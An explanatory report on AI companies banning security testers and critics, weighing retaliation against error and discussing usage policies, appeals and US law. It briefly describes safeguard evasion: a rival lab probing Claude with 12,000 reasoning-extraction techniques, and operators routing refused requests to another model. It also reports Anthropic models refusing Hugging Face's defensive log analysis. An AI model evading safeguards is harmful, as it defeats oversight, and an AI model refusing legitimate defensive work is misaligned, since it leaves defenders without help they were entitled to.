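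OpenAI closed his account on 23 October, about two days after the posts began. Its email had an appeal button but no details of the alleged "Cyber Abuse". He said he lost about $500 and a stock of resets, which let customers keep working after they reach a usage limit.

The press disagreed about what he had used OpenAI's tools for. Tom's Hardware wrote that he had used them to hack the television. He said he had used them only for reverse engineering (taking finished software apart to learn how it works) on his own machine. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reported his claim that OpenAI banned him after he used Codex, its coding tool, to reverse-engineer Samsung televisions. But according to CafeF, his post announcing the ban did not mention the television. In another reply, he said only that he had been working with various program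 files and wanted to know what had happened.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone who breaks into a television through its circuit board may not need a chatbot for that step, but may then want one to help read thousands of lines of unfamiliar code. If he called that work reverse engineering and a journalist called it part of a hack, both descriptions would be fair. OpenAI could settle this by saying which requests it flagged.

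On 24 October another user asked OpenAI to say whether people with standard access may analyse firmware and take control of devices they own, or whether they first need approval under its scheme for vetted security workers. CafeF found no public answer. The closest OpenAI came to one was an employee's reply on X two days later to criticism from the programmer Eric S. Raymond. The employee wrote that blocks of this kind were mostly accidental, that the boundaries were hard to draw, that Codex had never prohibited reverse engineering and that a fix was on the way. IBTimes UK identifies the employee as Tarun Gogineni, an engineer, and reports that he also said users should not be banned simply for reverse-engineering devices. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) attributes the remark to the X account "roon".

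The remark supports log4j's complaint that a "primitive classifier" had flagged him. But it was a social media post about a class of restrictions, not a company's finding about his account, and its writer may not have seen his file.

OpenAI restored the account on 3 November, eleven days after closing it. The only report of this is the article on 凤凰网, which reproduces the email that log4j posted. In the email, OpenAI said it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access and apologised. OpenAI did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy, as the article acknowledges, so the email doesn't support the article's claim that OpenAI humbly backed down and officially permitted any reverse engineering that isn't malicious. The apology also closely matches one that OpenAI had sent another customer that summer, so it was probably a standard letter.

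OpenAI admitted in its letter, even if it was a standard one, that the ban was a mistake. Midjourney never made such an admission to Southen or Boucher. OpenAI did not explain why the mistake happened or what led it to correct it. By November, several news sites had covered the case, a well-known programmer had complained and an employee had promised a fix. Publicity may have helped log4j, although OpenAI also restored accounts whose owners had not drawn such attention.

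Log4j told followers that he had spent the two weeks before the ban buying hardware to run AI models at home, because OpenAI's security checks kept interrupting him and other services cost too much. After the ban he bought three more machines. He warned others not to borrow money to do the same, and thought the expense made sense only for people with $50,000 to $100,000 to spare. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told IBTimes UK that overcautious safeguards were also pushing him to use his own hardware. He said he had used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

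### OpenAI's mistaken bans in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, four months before log4j lost his account, OpenAI announced on its status page that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It restored access the same day and emailed the people affected, according to the copy of the updates in IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). OpenAI did not give the number of accounts or the cause in these updates.

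More complaints followed later in the month, and they are harder to judge. *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, describes how the company closed an account on 21 June. The poster's team had been building a commercial app and using Codex to scan it for vulnerabilities, on servers the team owned. OpenAI rejected the appeal and called the decision final.

In another forum thread, *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a customer who did independent security work, and whom OpenAI had already vetted for such work, reported losing an account on 25 June. At least one other vetted customer in the thread had the same experience, so approval did not reliably prevent a ban. Several people said OpenAI rejected their appeals almost immediately, one within ten minutes. An OpenAI employee who signed as Mark G. replied that the team was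 investigating the bans and did not yet know the cause.

OpenAI later restored the account of the customer who started the thread and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. However, it had moved the account to the free tier, even though the customer had paid for a subscription on 7 June and lost access less than three weeks later.

The complaints may have different causes. Some people mentioned "Cyber Abuse", others had bought subscriptions through Google Play and suspected a billing fault, and one blamed a problem with OpenAI's fraud detection. Anyone angry about a ban can post in such a thread, including people who deserved to be banned. The employee's reply shows only that OpenAI thought the reports were worth investigating.

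None of these customers claimed to have exposed a flaw in an OpenAI model or in anyone else's product. If OpenAI was closing the accounts of security workers who had published nothing, it could have closed log4j's without seeing his posts about the television. In that case, the two-day gap between his posts and his ban is weaker evidence of a connection than it first appears. CafeF also found users in October who said they had lost accounts for "Cyber Abuse" without doing any security work. One said OpenAI had rejected an appeal with a form letter in under an hour, while another reported regaining access about 20 minutes after appealing several times. Nobody has verified these stories, and OpenAI has published no figures on such bans.

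### Anthropic and Google

On 10 April 2026 Anthropic suspended the account of Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, a platform on which users run AI agents through messaging apps. This is Anthropic's best-known suspension of a named developer, but it did not involve a flaw report. In an email he posted, Anthropic cited "suspicious signals" and a violation of its usage policy. Anthropic restored his account within hours, as Mint reported in *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*.

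Anthropic gave no public reason for the ban. Earlier that week it had announced that platforms like OpenClaw could no longer use Claude, its chatbot, because of the load they put on its computers. Steinberger said he had been trying to get one Claude feature working with OpenClaw after someone he called Boris had confirmed that a classifier bug was blocking it, not a deliberate decision. He thought these attempts had got him banned. If so, Anthropic's systems banned him for working around their own fault. His recent move to OpenAI, a direct competitor, is an unlikely reason for the ban, since Anthropic let him back the same day.

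People who reverse-engineer devices have complained about Anthropic too, though about refusals rather than bans. Users of Claude Code, its coding tool, reported safety warnings and refusals when they tried to turn compiled programs back into readable code, according to IBTimes UK. Cybernews wrote that Anthropic had "silently killed" this use, but scattered complaints are not enough to support that claim. A refusal harms the user much less than a ban, because the user keeps the account and its history and can try another task.

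Refusals can still hurt people defending themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. 凤凰网 recounts that Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models treated the attack logs as an attack and refused many of the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct about 17,000 of the agents' actions. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials and attack data from leaving the company.

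Mark Russo, who makes mobile apps, uploaded a widely used AI training dataset called NudeNet to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained images of child sexual abuse. Google suspended his accounts and told him that the content was a severe violation and might be illegal, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. Russo reported the dataset to child protection organisations. One of them, C3P, found abuse images in it and notified the site that hosted it, which removed the dataset.

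Google rejected two appeals from Russo, then looked at the case again after 404 Media's reporter asked about it, according to the longer copy of the article on the social network Poliverso. More than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet. The reporter knew of no other developer who had lost an account over NudeNet, and no one else whose report had led to its removal.

Google had good reason to act on the upload. Companies can't leave such images in place while they work out whether the person who stored them is innocent, and automated detection did find real abuse material. The suspension also came before Russo could have reported anything, so it was not punishment for speaking up. The complaint against Google is that it upheld its decision both times Russo explained himself, and he was locked out for months.

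### The cases compared

The table lists these cases and the Midjourney bans. In the named cases, only Midjourney banned people after they had published a flaw in its own model. The evidence in the last column is about the ban unless the entry mentions the flaw.

| Person | Company | Flaw | Time from publication to ban | Stated reason | Outcome | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
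| Eliot Higgins, 2023 | Midjourney | Fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest; he made no complaint about the model | About two days | None | He did not contest the ban | His word; no comment from the company |
| Justin Brown, 2023 | Midjourney | Fake photographs of politicians | Almost at once | None given directly | He lost the account | His word |
| Reid Southen, 2023–24 | Midjourney | Near copies of film frames | Within 12 hours of his first posts | None | Repeated bans | Mostly his word; others reproduced the flaw |
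| Tim Boucher, 2024 | Midjourney | Nude images that got past the filter | 18 days after his blog post; under 24 hours after a news article | A link to the moderation guidelines | He lost the account and his pictures | The message he published; the Daily Dot reproduced the flaw |
| Unnamed testers, before March 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection, Midjourney | Withheld | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Statement by Longpre and colleagues, without details |
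| Users of o1, 2024 | OpenAI | Attempts to reveal hidden reasoning | Warnings during use, not bans | Circumventing safeguards | Threat to withdraw the reasoning models | Users' posts and the text of the email |
| Mark Russo, 2025 | Google | Abuse images in another party's dataset | Ban came before his report | Child abuse material in his account | Two failed appeals; a new review after a press enquiry | Good, but from one news outlet |
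| Peter Steinberger, 2026 | Anthropic | No flaw report | Does not apply | "Suspicious signals" and a policy violation | Restored within hours | The email he posted; cause unconfirmed |
| Security workers on OpenAI's forum, June 2026 | OpenAI | No flaw report | Does not apply | "Cyber Abuse" in some cases | At least one restored with an apology; other appeals rejected | Users' posts; an employee confirmed an investigation |
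| log4j, 2026 | OpenAI | Data collection by a Samsung television | About two days | "Cyber Abuse" | Restored after 11 days with an apology | The emails he posted; one outlet for the reinstatement; trigger unconfirmed |

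## Are such bans retaliation, error or ordinary enforcement?

A ban is retaliation if the company imposed it because the user published a flaw, and would have left the account open if the user had done the same testing and said nothing. It is an error if the company would restore the account after a proper review. It is ordinary enforcement if the user broke a rule and the company treated them like anyone else who breaks it. Outsiders should see different evidence in each case.

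| Evidence | Retaliation | Error | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after publication, even if the testing ended weeks earlier | Unrelated to publication, often alongside many other bans | Soon after the forbidden prompts, whether or not anyone published the results |
| Stated reason | None, or a rule the company rarely applies | An accusation that doesn't fit what the user did | A rule the user did break |
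| Similar users who stayed silent | They keep their accounts | Some lose theirs too | They lose theirs about as often |
| Response to appeal | Refusal or silence, whatever the evidence | Restored once a person reads the file | Refusal, with the rule named |

The comparison with silent users is the best of these tests because it comes closest to the definition of retaliation. It is also the hardest to carry out, since people who don't publicize their testing tend not to publicize their bans either. Southen could only point to people who had posted similar pictures without being banned, and who were less critical but not silent.

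The reason a company gives for a ban is weaker evidence of its motive. A vague notice saves the company work whatever the motive, so its vagueness is little evidence of retaliation. Even an accurate notice can mislead, because usage policies are so broad that an employee who wanted to get rid of a tester could nearly always find a rule the tester had broken. The outcome of an appeal can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's apology to log4j makes an error the most likely explanation of his ban, but a company that had punished someone and then regretted the publicity might apologise too.

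The explanations can also overlap. An employee might read a critical article, look up the author's account and find real violations. The ban is enforcement if the company also acts against violators it learns about in other ways, and retaliation if it acts only against critics.

### How much a same-day ban proves

People who allege retaliation usually start with the timing of the ban. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the company was to ban the person anyway.

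Imagine 2,000 people who each publish a flaw. In 1 case out of 20 the company wants to punish the author, which makes 100 cases, and it then has a 1 in 2 chance of banning them the same day. That gives 50 bans. In the other 1,900 cases the company has no such wish, and the chance that it bans the author that day for some other reason is 1 in 100. That gives 19 more. So 69 people lose their accounts on the day they publish, and retaliation explains 50 of the bans, or about 72%. In one line:

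(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

The figure of 1 in 100 might be right for an ordinary customer, but someone about to publish a flaw has probably spent days typing prompts that the usage policy forbids. Suppose heavy testing alone brings a ban 1 time in 5. The company would then ban 380 of the 1,900 authors it has no wish to punish, and retaliation would explain only 50 of the 430 bans, or about 12%. A ban on the day of publication would multiply the odds of retaliation by only 2.5, compared with 50 under the first assumption.

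The estimate also depends on how much a person suspects companies to begin with. Someone who thinks companies want to punish 1 author in 5 would put the chance of retaliation at about 38%, even with the higher figure for heavy testing. So people who agree on every date in a case can still disagree about whether the ban was retaliation.

Southen was posting picture after picture in the hours before his first ban, so the second version probably fits him better than the first. Boucher, by contrast, kept his account for over two weeks after publishing his collection of nude images. If he had tested every day, with a 1 in 5 risk of a ban each day, his chance of lasting 14 days would have been about 4%. Nobody outside Midjourney knows how many of those days he spent testing, but the fact that he kept his account suggests that heavy use alone did not often get people banned there. That makes the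 ban a day after the news article more suspicious, though the tests on 31 January remain another possible cause.

Publishing a flaw can also lead to a ban when the company has no wish to punish the tester. Anthropic finds violations through its own detection systems and user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). A tester who publicizes a popular product's flaws may annoy its fans, some of whom may report the tester's account. The company might then act on the complaint without knowing that it was a response to criticism.

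A ban is also more likely to follow a complaint by coincidence when companies close accounts in waves. Anyone who publishes complaints about OpenAI every week will eventually publish one just before a wave. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* describes unverified reports that OpenAI closed a wave of accounts on 7 November 2026, including those of customers paying $200 a month as well as free or shared accounts.

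### How an accurate filter accuses mostly innocent people

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if abusers are rare. In another invented example, a company has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to abusers. Its misuse classifier catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 abusers and about 10,000 innocent users, so more than nine out of ten flags are wrong.

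Cutting the classifier's false positives tenfold would still leave about 1,000, more than the 900 abusers. The company could do better by reviewing flagged accounts before deciding whether to close them. Having people read 11,000 files is expensive but possible, unlike having them read 10 million.

Most of the 10,000 might be people such as novelists or nurses who asked an odd question once. Good-faith testers ask such questions all day, so the classifier would flag far more than 0.1% of them. To those testers, the company would seem to be going after its critics, even if nobody there had heard of them.

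The example assumes that abuse is rare, which is reasonable for attack planning but not for fake accounts. The anonymous campaign site No AI Lockout cites Anthropic's disclosures that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. Many of these may have belonged to resellers and fraudsters who open accounts by the thousand, and a classifier aimed at them would be right much more often than the one in the example.

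Anthropic also counted 52,000 appeals in those six months, and about 3% (1,700) succeeded. That isn't a reliable error rate for bans, because Anthropic decides the appeals itself and about 27 bans went uncontested for every appeal. People who don't appeal may be fraudsters who open another account or innocent users who give up. The figures don't separate testers from other customers, so they can't show whether researchers fare better or worse.

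Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. Bans more than doubled in the second half, while appeals rose by only about 50%. This would happen if most of the additional bans hit fake accounts, or if users had come to think appeals were useless.

### OpenAI's mass suspension of June 2026

OpenAI's mistaken suspensions of 5 June 2026 show how easily a user could take an error for punishment. According to the company's updates, as copied in Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), OpenAI began investigating login problems at 13:26 UTC but did not say until 15:19 that it had suspended accounts by mistake. Suspended users had no official explanation for nearly two hours. Anyone who had recommended a competitor's chatbot that morning, or complained about OpenAI in public, could have argued convincingly from the timing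 that the suspension was punishment.

The claim that a ban was retaliation against one person is not believable when people with nothing in common lost their accounts at the same moment. In *Codex Account Just Got Banned*, a forum thread about suspensions from OpenAI's coding tool, one user wrote that they had received the same email at the same time as someone else and that this couldn't be a coincidence. That was a sensible inference, but it only shows that the bans had a common cause, which might have been a broken classifier or a deliberate sweep against one kind of use.

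It is harder to tell who belongs to the group. A computer science student wrote in *Account Suspension Appeal* that OpenAI had banned him at 17:53 UTC on 5 June. The error may have caused his ban, or he may have been banned for an unrelated reason. OpenAI had declared a full recovery on its status page at 16:09, but it was still finding more affected users at 21:19 and didn't close the incident until the next morning. When he posted, his appeals had gone unanswered for days while other people got their accounts back.

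Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, had the opposite problem, because OpenAI did answer his appeal. He lives in the Baltics, so he found his account closed before most Americans were awake. He appealed at once and got what he took for an automatic refusal. Later that day, OpenAI told everyone to wait while it restored the accounts. He says people who hadn't appealed got theirs back, but support staff could not reverse the decision on his appeal.

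An OpenAI employee disputed this, saying that Madbaron had lost his account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed his case manually. The employee had earlier dated the mass suspension to 5 July, a month late, so the dates in the exchange are not very reliable. Time zones may also explain the disagreement, because early morning on 5 June in the Baltics is still the evening of 4 June in California. If OpenAI's records use Californian time, both of them could be right about when the ban happened, and Madbaron could have been one of the first people affected by the error. If not, OpenAI banned him separately and he mistook his ban for part of the mass suspension.

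His case weakens the appeal test. A final refusal normally suggests that the company has reviewed the account and stands by the ban. But according to the support message he posted, OpenAI's final decisions stayed final even if they came before a broader fix, so such a refusal is weak evidence that the ban was right.

### The case for strict enforcement

Developers can accept that their filters make mistakes and still argue that looser enforcement would be worse. Their best evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, which describes attempts to misuse Claude over the previous eight months, including five cases concerning biology.

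The first began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to study changes that could help the chikungunya virus spread and evade the immune system. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform's operators disguised the origin of their traffic, used a service that kept no record of the conversations, and sent any requests Claude refused on to a competitor's model.

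In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude through a rented American server and using a private email address. The classifiers restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that Claude's help had been mostly clerical. In the third case, a customer of a reseller that served more than a dozen people had Claude draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier did not block it because the applicant proposed to weaken the virus.

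The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims such as new painkillers. One of them asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports. The classifier mostly allowed their work too, because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons. The company banned both for getting around its regional restrictions, not for the biology.

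Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases without claiming to know what the scientists wanted. It wrote of them, "We do not assert that they intended harm". CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that the company "can't" assert this, which is a little different, since a company may decline to make an accusation for reasons other than a lack of proof.

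Anthropic had a serious argument for acting without proof of intent. Someone who announces a plan to hurt people is probably an amateur, so a company that waits for such proof will mostly catch amateurs. A competent group presents each request as ordinary science, and the scientists who type the requests may believe that it is. Anthropic's example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. The company can see a warning only in the pattern of the institution, the disguised location and the vague reports, and if it waits until it is certain, it may be too late to prevent harm.

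In the classifier example, 10,000 mistaken flags for 900 correct ones would be hard to justify if the abusers were sending spam, but easier to defend if one of them could start an epidemic. Anthropic told reporters that it had erred on the side of caution in all five cases because of the possible consequences, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

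Two other cases in Anthropic's report are more relevant to testers. In one, a rival laboratory sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and then used the techniques that worked in a much larger campaign to copy its abilities. A red teamer testing the same safeguard would also try many techniques and note which ones worked. In the other case, an extortionist who had broken into several companies claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of his victims. If he was telling the truth, he had the record of a legitimate security researcher while extorting the companies that had paid him.

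The best reason for keeping ban notices vague is that evaders would quickly learn from detailed ones. The operators of the chikungunya platform were back under new identities within days of the bans. They had written an automatic test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. People that methodical would study any notice that told them which message had given them away.

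Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents. The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that the company makes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them uncritically. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. His description goes further than Anthropic's, and reviewing a report isn't the same as inspecting the accounts. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and acknowledged that most of the about 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

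### Why real abuse does not excuse silence

Even if every detail of the biology cases is right, they justify closing accounts quickly on incomplete evidence, but not refusing to tell someone weeks later which rule they broke. A company can suspend an account in seconds and still have a person read the file the following week. Closing an account ends the danger from that account, so a fair review afterwards adds little risk.

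The argument about helping evaders is stronger, but it only justifies withholding how the company detected a user, and the company could still name the rule it says the user broke. Anthropic said publicly that it had banned the two toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions. It could have told the researchers the same thing without explaining how it had located them. A tester told that the ban was for "attempts to extract hidden reasoning" could stop, apply for permission or contest the claim, while a determined rival would learn only that the company had noticed.

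Developers already give reasons when they want the public to know about a ban. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, and explains why the company closed them. By contrast, cucumberEl, who had paid OpenAI for more than three years, said in *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions* that he had received no evidence, no specific reason and no confirmation that a person had reviewed his case. OpenAI can't write a report on every closed account, but it doesn't need a team of investigators to name the rule behind a ban.

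A serious appeals process looks manageable on Anthropic's figures, though a developer might worry that fake accounts would flood it. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in six months, or about 280 a day. At ten minutes each, six people could review a day's appeals in one working day. Ten minutes is long enough to notice that a supposed hacker was scanning his own server, though too short for an investigation. Hard cases would take much longer, and the number of appeals might rise if the process worked better.

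The disputed bans also lack the concealment that made the biology cases suspicious. Southen and Boucher published what they were doing under their own names. Southen did open new accounts after his first ban, which counts as evasion under most companies' rules, but he had already said publicly who he was and what he was testing. Openness doesn't prove good faith, as the extortionist's bounties show, but it is evidence that a reviewer could consider and a classifier reading prompts can't.

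Mistaken bans can also damage reputations. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, wrote that the users in the five cases had attempted "malicious activity", a phrase Anthropic had used to introduce its whole report, including the sections on spies and extortionists. The scientists in those cases are protected by their anonymity. A security researcher who publicly asks for help after receiving a ban notice for "Cyber Abuse" loses that protection, and followers or clients may assume the accusation has some basis.

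### The records that would settle a disputed case

Almost everything that could settle a dispute about motive is in the company's files. The most useful records would be:

- **The trigger, with its exact time.** If a classifier flagged the account before the tester published anything, publication did not set off the flag. For Boucher, a flag on 31 January would point to the prompts, and one on 2 February to the article.
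- **The log of who opened the account.** An employee who searched for the tester's name an hour after an article appeared was responding to the article, whatever violations the search turned up.
- **What happened to similar accounts.** The company could find users who sent comparable prompts in the same weeks and published nothing, and count how many it banned. The result would replace the invented 1 in 5 in the timing example with a real number.
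- **Staff messages about the tester.** These come closest to direct evidence of motive. Their absence proves less, because people can talk without writing anything down.
- **The appeal file.** It would show whether a person read the case and what they looked at.

The company has good reasons not to publish most of this comparison, because it involves other customers' private prompts. An independent reviewer could examine the accounts and release only the counts. If 40 users had tested as heavily as the critic but had not reported flaws publicly, bans on 30 of them would suggest ordinary enforcement, while bans on none would make retaliation more plausible.

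Testers can keep some evidence themselves, chiefly the ban notice and the time and time zone of each prompt. A few hours' difference could determine whether Madbaron's ban was part of the mass suspension. Pingoru's copy of OpenAI's status updates is also useful, because a company can rewrite its own status page. These records don't show why a company acted, but they can rule out explanations that don't fit the dates.

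## What allows a company to ban a tester, and what limits it?

A company can usually ban a tester without relying on a statute, because the contract the tester accepted to get the account lets the company close it. Two American laws, one on computer intrusion and one on copyright, could also expose a tester to a lawsuit or prosecution. The laws that might restrain the company are mostly European and only partly cover chatbots.

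### What users agree not to do

OpenAI has the bluntest rule. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" as forbidden uses, alongside terrorism and weapons development. OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited safety testing", and its changelog doesn't show when it added the rule.

Read literally, OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing covers much more than jailbreaks. A reporter who opens an account to see how ChatGPT answers a suicidal teenager is testing its safety, and breaks the rule unless OpenAI asked for the test, even if the model behaves perfectly. Another part of the policy allows research and "model evaluation and benchmarking", but only within OpenAI's limits on training rival models and extracting hidden reasoning. A university group that measures how often ChatGPT refuses dangerous requests could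 be doing permitted benchmarking or forbidden safety testing, and the policy is unclear about which.

OpenAI can grant exceptions to "specific partners" case by case. It considers who the partner is, what they propose to do and what safeguards they have, and it may require written terms. Its only example is national security and law enforcement work. A critic of OpenAI could apply, but would then need OpenAI's approval to test its models.

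Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is narrower. It forbids users to intentionally bypass guardrails, for instance by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". A tester who asks an ordinary question and records a bad answer hasn't bypassed anything, and Anthropic invites users to report harmful outputs by email or with a button. Under the policy, running into a block is not in itself a violation. But the policy counts "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as a way of bypassing guardrails, so a tester who requests forbidden material to see whether Claude refuses may break the policy just by asking.

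Anthropic's policy also permits lawful security research on systems that the user owns. This would seem to cover log4j, who took control of his own television, if he had been using Claude. OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly permit such research, but it only forbids breaking into "another's system or property", which implies that a user's own property is different. Anthropic's policy also forbids banned users from returning through a new account, which Southen did at Midjourney.

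Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bars attempts to get around safety protections, including by prompt injection, which means inserting instructions that override those of the model's maker. An archived version of Google's rules for cloud customers goes further, forbidding customers from testing the services to find "limitations or vulnerabilities" unless the contract expressly allows it. According to *Prohibited Conduct and Abuse Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, Google's general terms forbid jailbreaking and adversarial prompting outside authorised testing programmes.

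Meta and Midjourney had similar prohibitions when Longpre and colleagues compared developers' policies in March 2024. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told users in its 2025 acceptable use policy to respect its guardrails unless they belonged to an official red team or had other permission. The basic rule has hardly changed since 2024, though it has become more explicit in places. Midjourney had already added its clause on attempted infringement, and OpenAI now mentions safety testing by name. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement also bars business customers from bypassing safety mitigations.

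A tester who obeys all these rules could still break a catch-all clause. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Nearly every published flaw harms the maker's reputation a little, so Anthropic could in theory use the clause against a journalist who printed an embarrassing answer. It has not done so in any documented case, and lawyers write broad clauses for many reasons, but the terms do not guarantee that publishing is safe.

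### Reasons and appeals

The companies can cut off a user without proving a breach. Anthropic may end a user's access without notice if it believes the user has broken the terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to close an account if it determines that the user broke the rules, or that their use, even if it broke no rule, "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". Google's terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, allow suspension for material or repeated breaches, or if Google reasonably believes that a user's conduct causes harm or liability.

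OpenAI promises only that it "may notify you with details and reasons" when it takes action against a user, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Google goes further in its stated policy, which is to notify users in the product or by email once it has confirmed a violation. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* gives three general grounds for bans: repeated breaches of the usage policy, signing up from an unsupported country and breaches of the terms. It doesn't promise to tell banned users which ground applied.

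In November 2026 Business Today described OpenAI's new procedure for temporarily suspending personal accounts after requests for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI says it will email these users the reason, the length of the suspension and a link for appeals. They get a firmer promise of an explanation than someone accused of "Cyber Abuse" for studying a television, even though they are suspended over one of the gravest kinds of misuse.

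Appeals have improved since 2024, at least in form. OpenAI introduced its appeals process in the same revision of its terms that banned circumventing its security measures (Bai, 2023, *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts*). Anthropic had no appeals process in the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, but banned users can now log in and appeal through a form. They can also export their data, although Anthropic may restrict what they get depending on the violation. In 2024, Midjourney offered an appeal but no justification for its bans, and Meta offered neither.

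Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, a success rate of just over 10%, up from about 3%. Anthropic doesn't explain the higher success rate, which could reflect worse detection, fairer reviewers or one large mistake that it corrected in bulk.

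The new figures also weaken the argument that a serious review of every appeal would be cheap. At ten minutes per appeal, and allowing for weekends, Anthropic would have needed about eight full-time reviewers in late 2025 and about 64 in early 2026. A company of its size can afford 64 reviewers, but it would find it harder to investigate every appeal as carefully as a disputed case like Boucher's requires.

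OpenAI says only that it "may reassess" a case after an appeal, but it promises to reverse its decision if the appeal succeeds. It also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process with plainly unfounded submissions. In Britain, it aims to complete reviews within ten business days, though complex cases may take longer, according to OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act*. Log4j waited eleven calendar days in total, which is within that target.

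### Money and the cost of suing

Anthropic does not refund subscribers it bans for breaking the terms. If it ends a subscription for any other reason, it refunds the unused part of the fee to those who bought through its website. Because Anthropic itself makes the accusation, it determines whether the subscriber gets a refund. Its *Credit Terms* also make prepaid credits non-refundable.

OpenAI generally doesn't refund payments unless the law requires it. Its *Service credit terms* (2026) let it cancel a prepaid balance along with the account. However, OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* makes an exception for unused credits, which may qualify for a refund after a confirmed "incorrect account restriction". An apology like the one log4j received would be good evidence for a refund claim, though the exception doesn't cover subscription fees.

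Suing over a ban is rarely worth the expense. Anthropic caps its liability to a consumer at the fees paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI uses twelve months instead of six. A tester who lost a year's research could recover only about the price of the subscription, unless a court refused to enforce the cap.

OpenAI also requires most American customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and forbids them to join a class action. They can opt out within 30 days of opening the account, but few people think to do so before they have a dispute. They can still use small claims court. The arbitration clause makes an exception for court orders to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of the service, which mainly helps OpenAI. The company could go straight to court to stop a tester, but a tester who wanted the account back would usually have to arbitrate.

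Anthropic's terms send disputes to the courts in San Francisco, so a case there would leave a public record. But the terms are harsher on testers in other ways. Users agree not to oppose a court order that stops them from breaking the rules on use, and they promise to cover Anthropic's legal costs from any actual or alleged breach. A judge might not enforce these clauses fully against a researcher, but a freelance artist would still have to hire a lawyer to find out.

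American users can also appeal to the duty to act in good faith. California law, which governs both companies' terms, implies this duty in every contract. A tester could argue that closing an account to punish criticism breaches it. But courts don't usually let this implied duty override a power that the contract expressly grants. The constitutional guarantee of free speech doesn't prevent such bans, because it restrains the government, not private companies.

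### The computer intrusion law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to take information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. Companies can also sue under the Act, but they usually have to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Congress wrote the Act with intruders in mind, whereas a tester normally has an account and a password, so the question is whether breaking the usage policy turns permitted access into a crime.

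The Supreme Court made that reading much harder to defend in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer in Georgia had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. The majority held that he had not broken the Act, because he was allowed to use the database and his bad motive didn't change that. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they enter parts of a system that are closed to them, such as particular files or databases. The majority warned that the government's broader reading would make criminals of ordinary people who break workplace computer rules.

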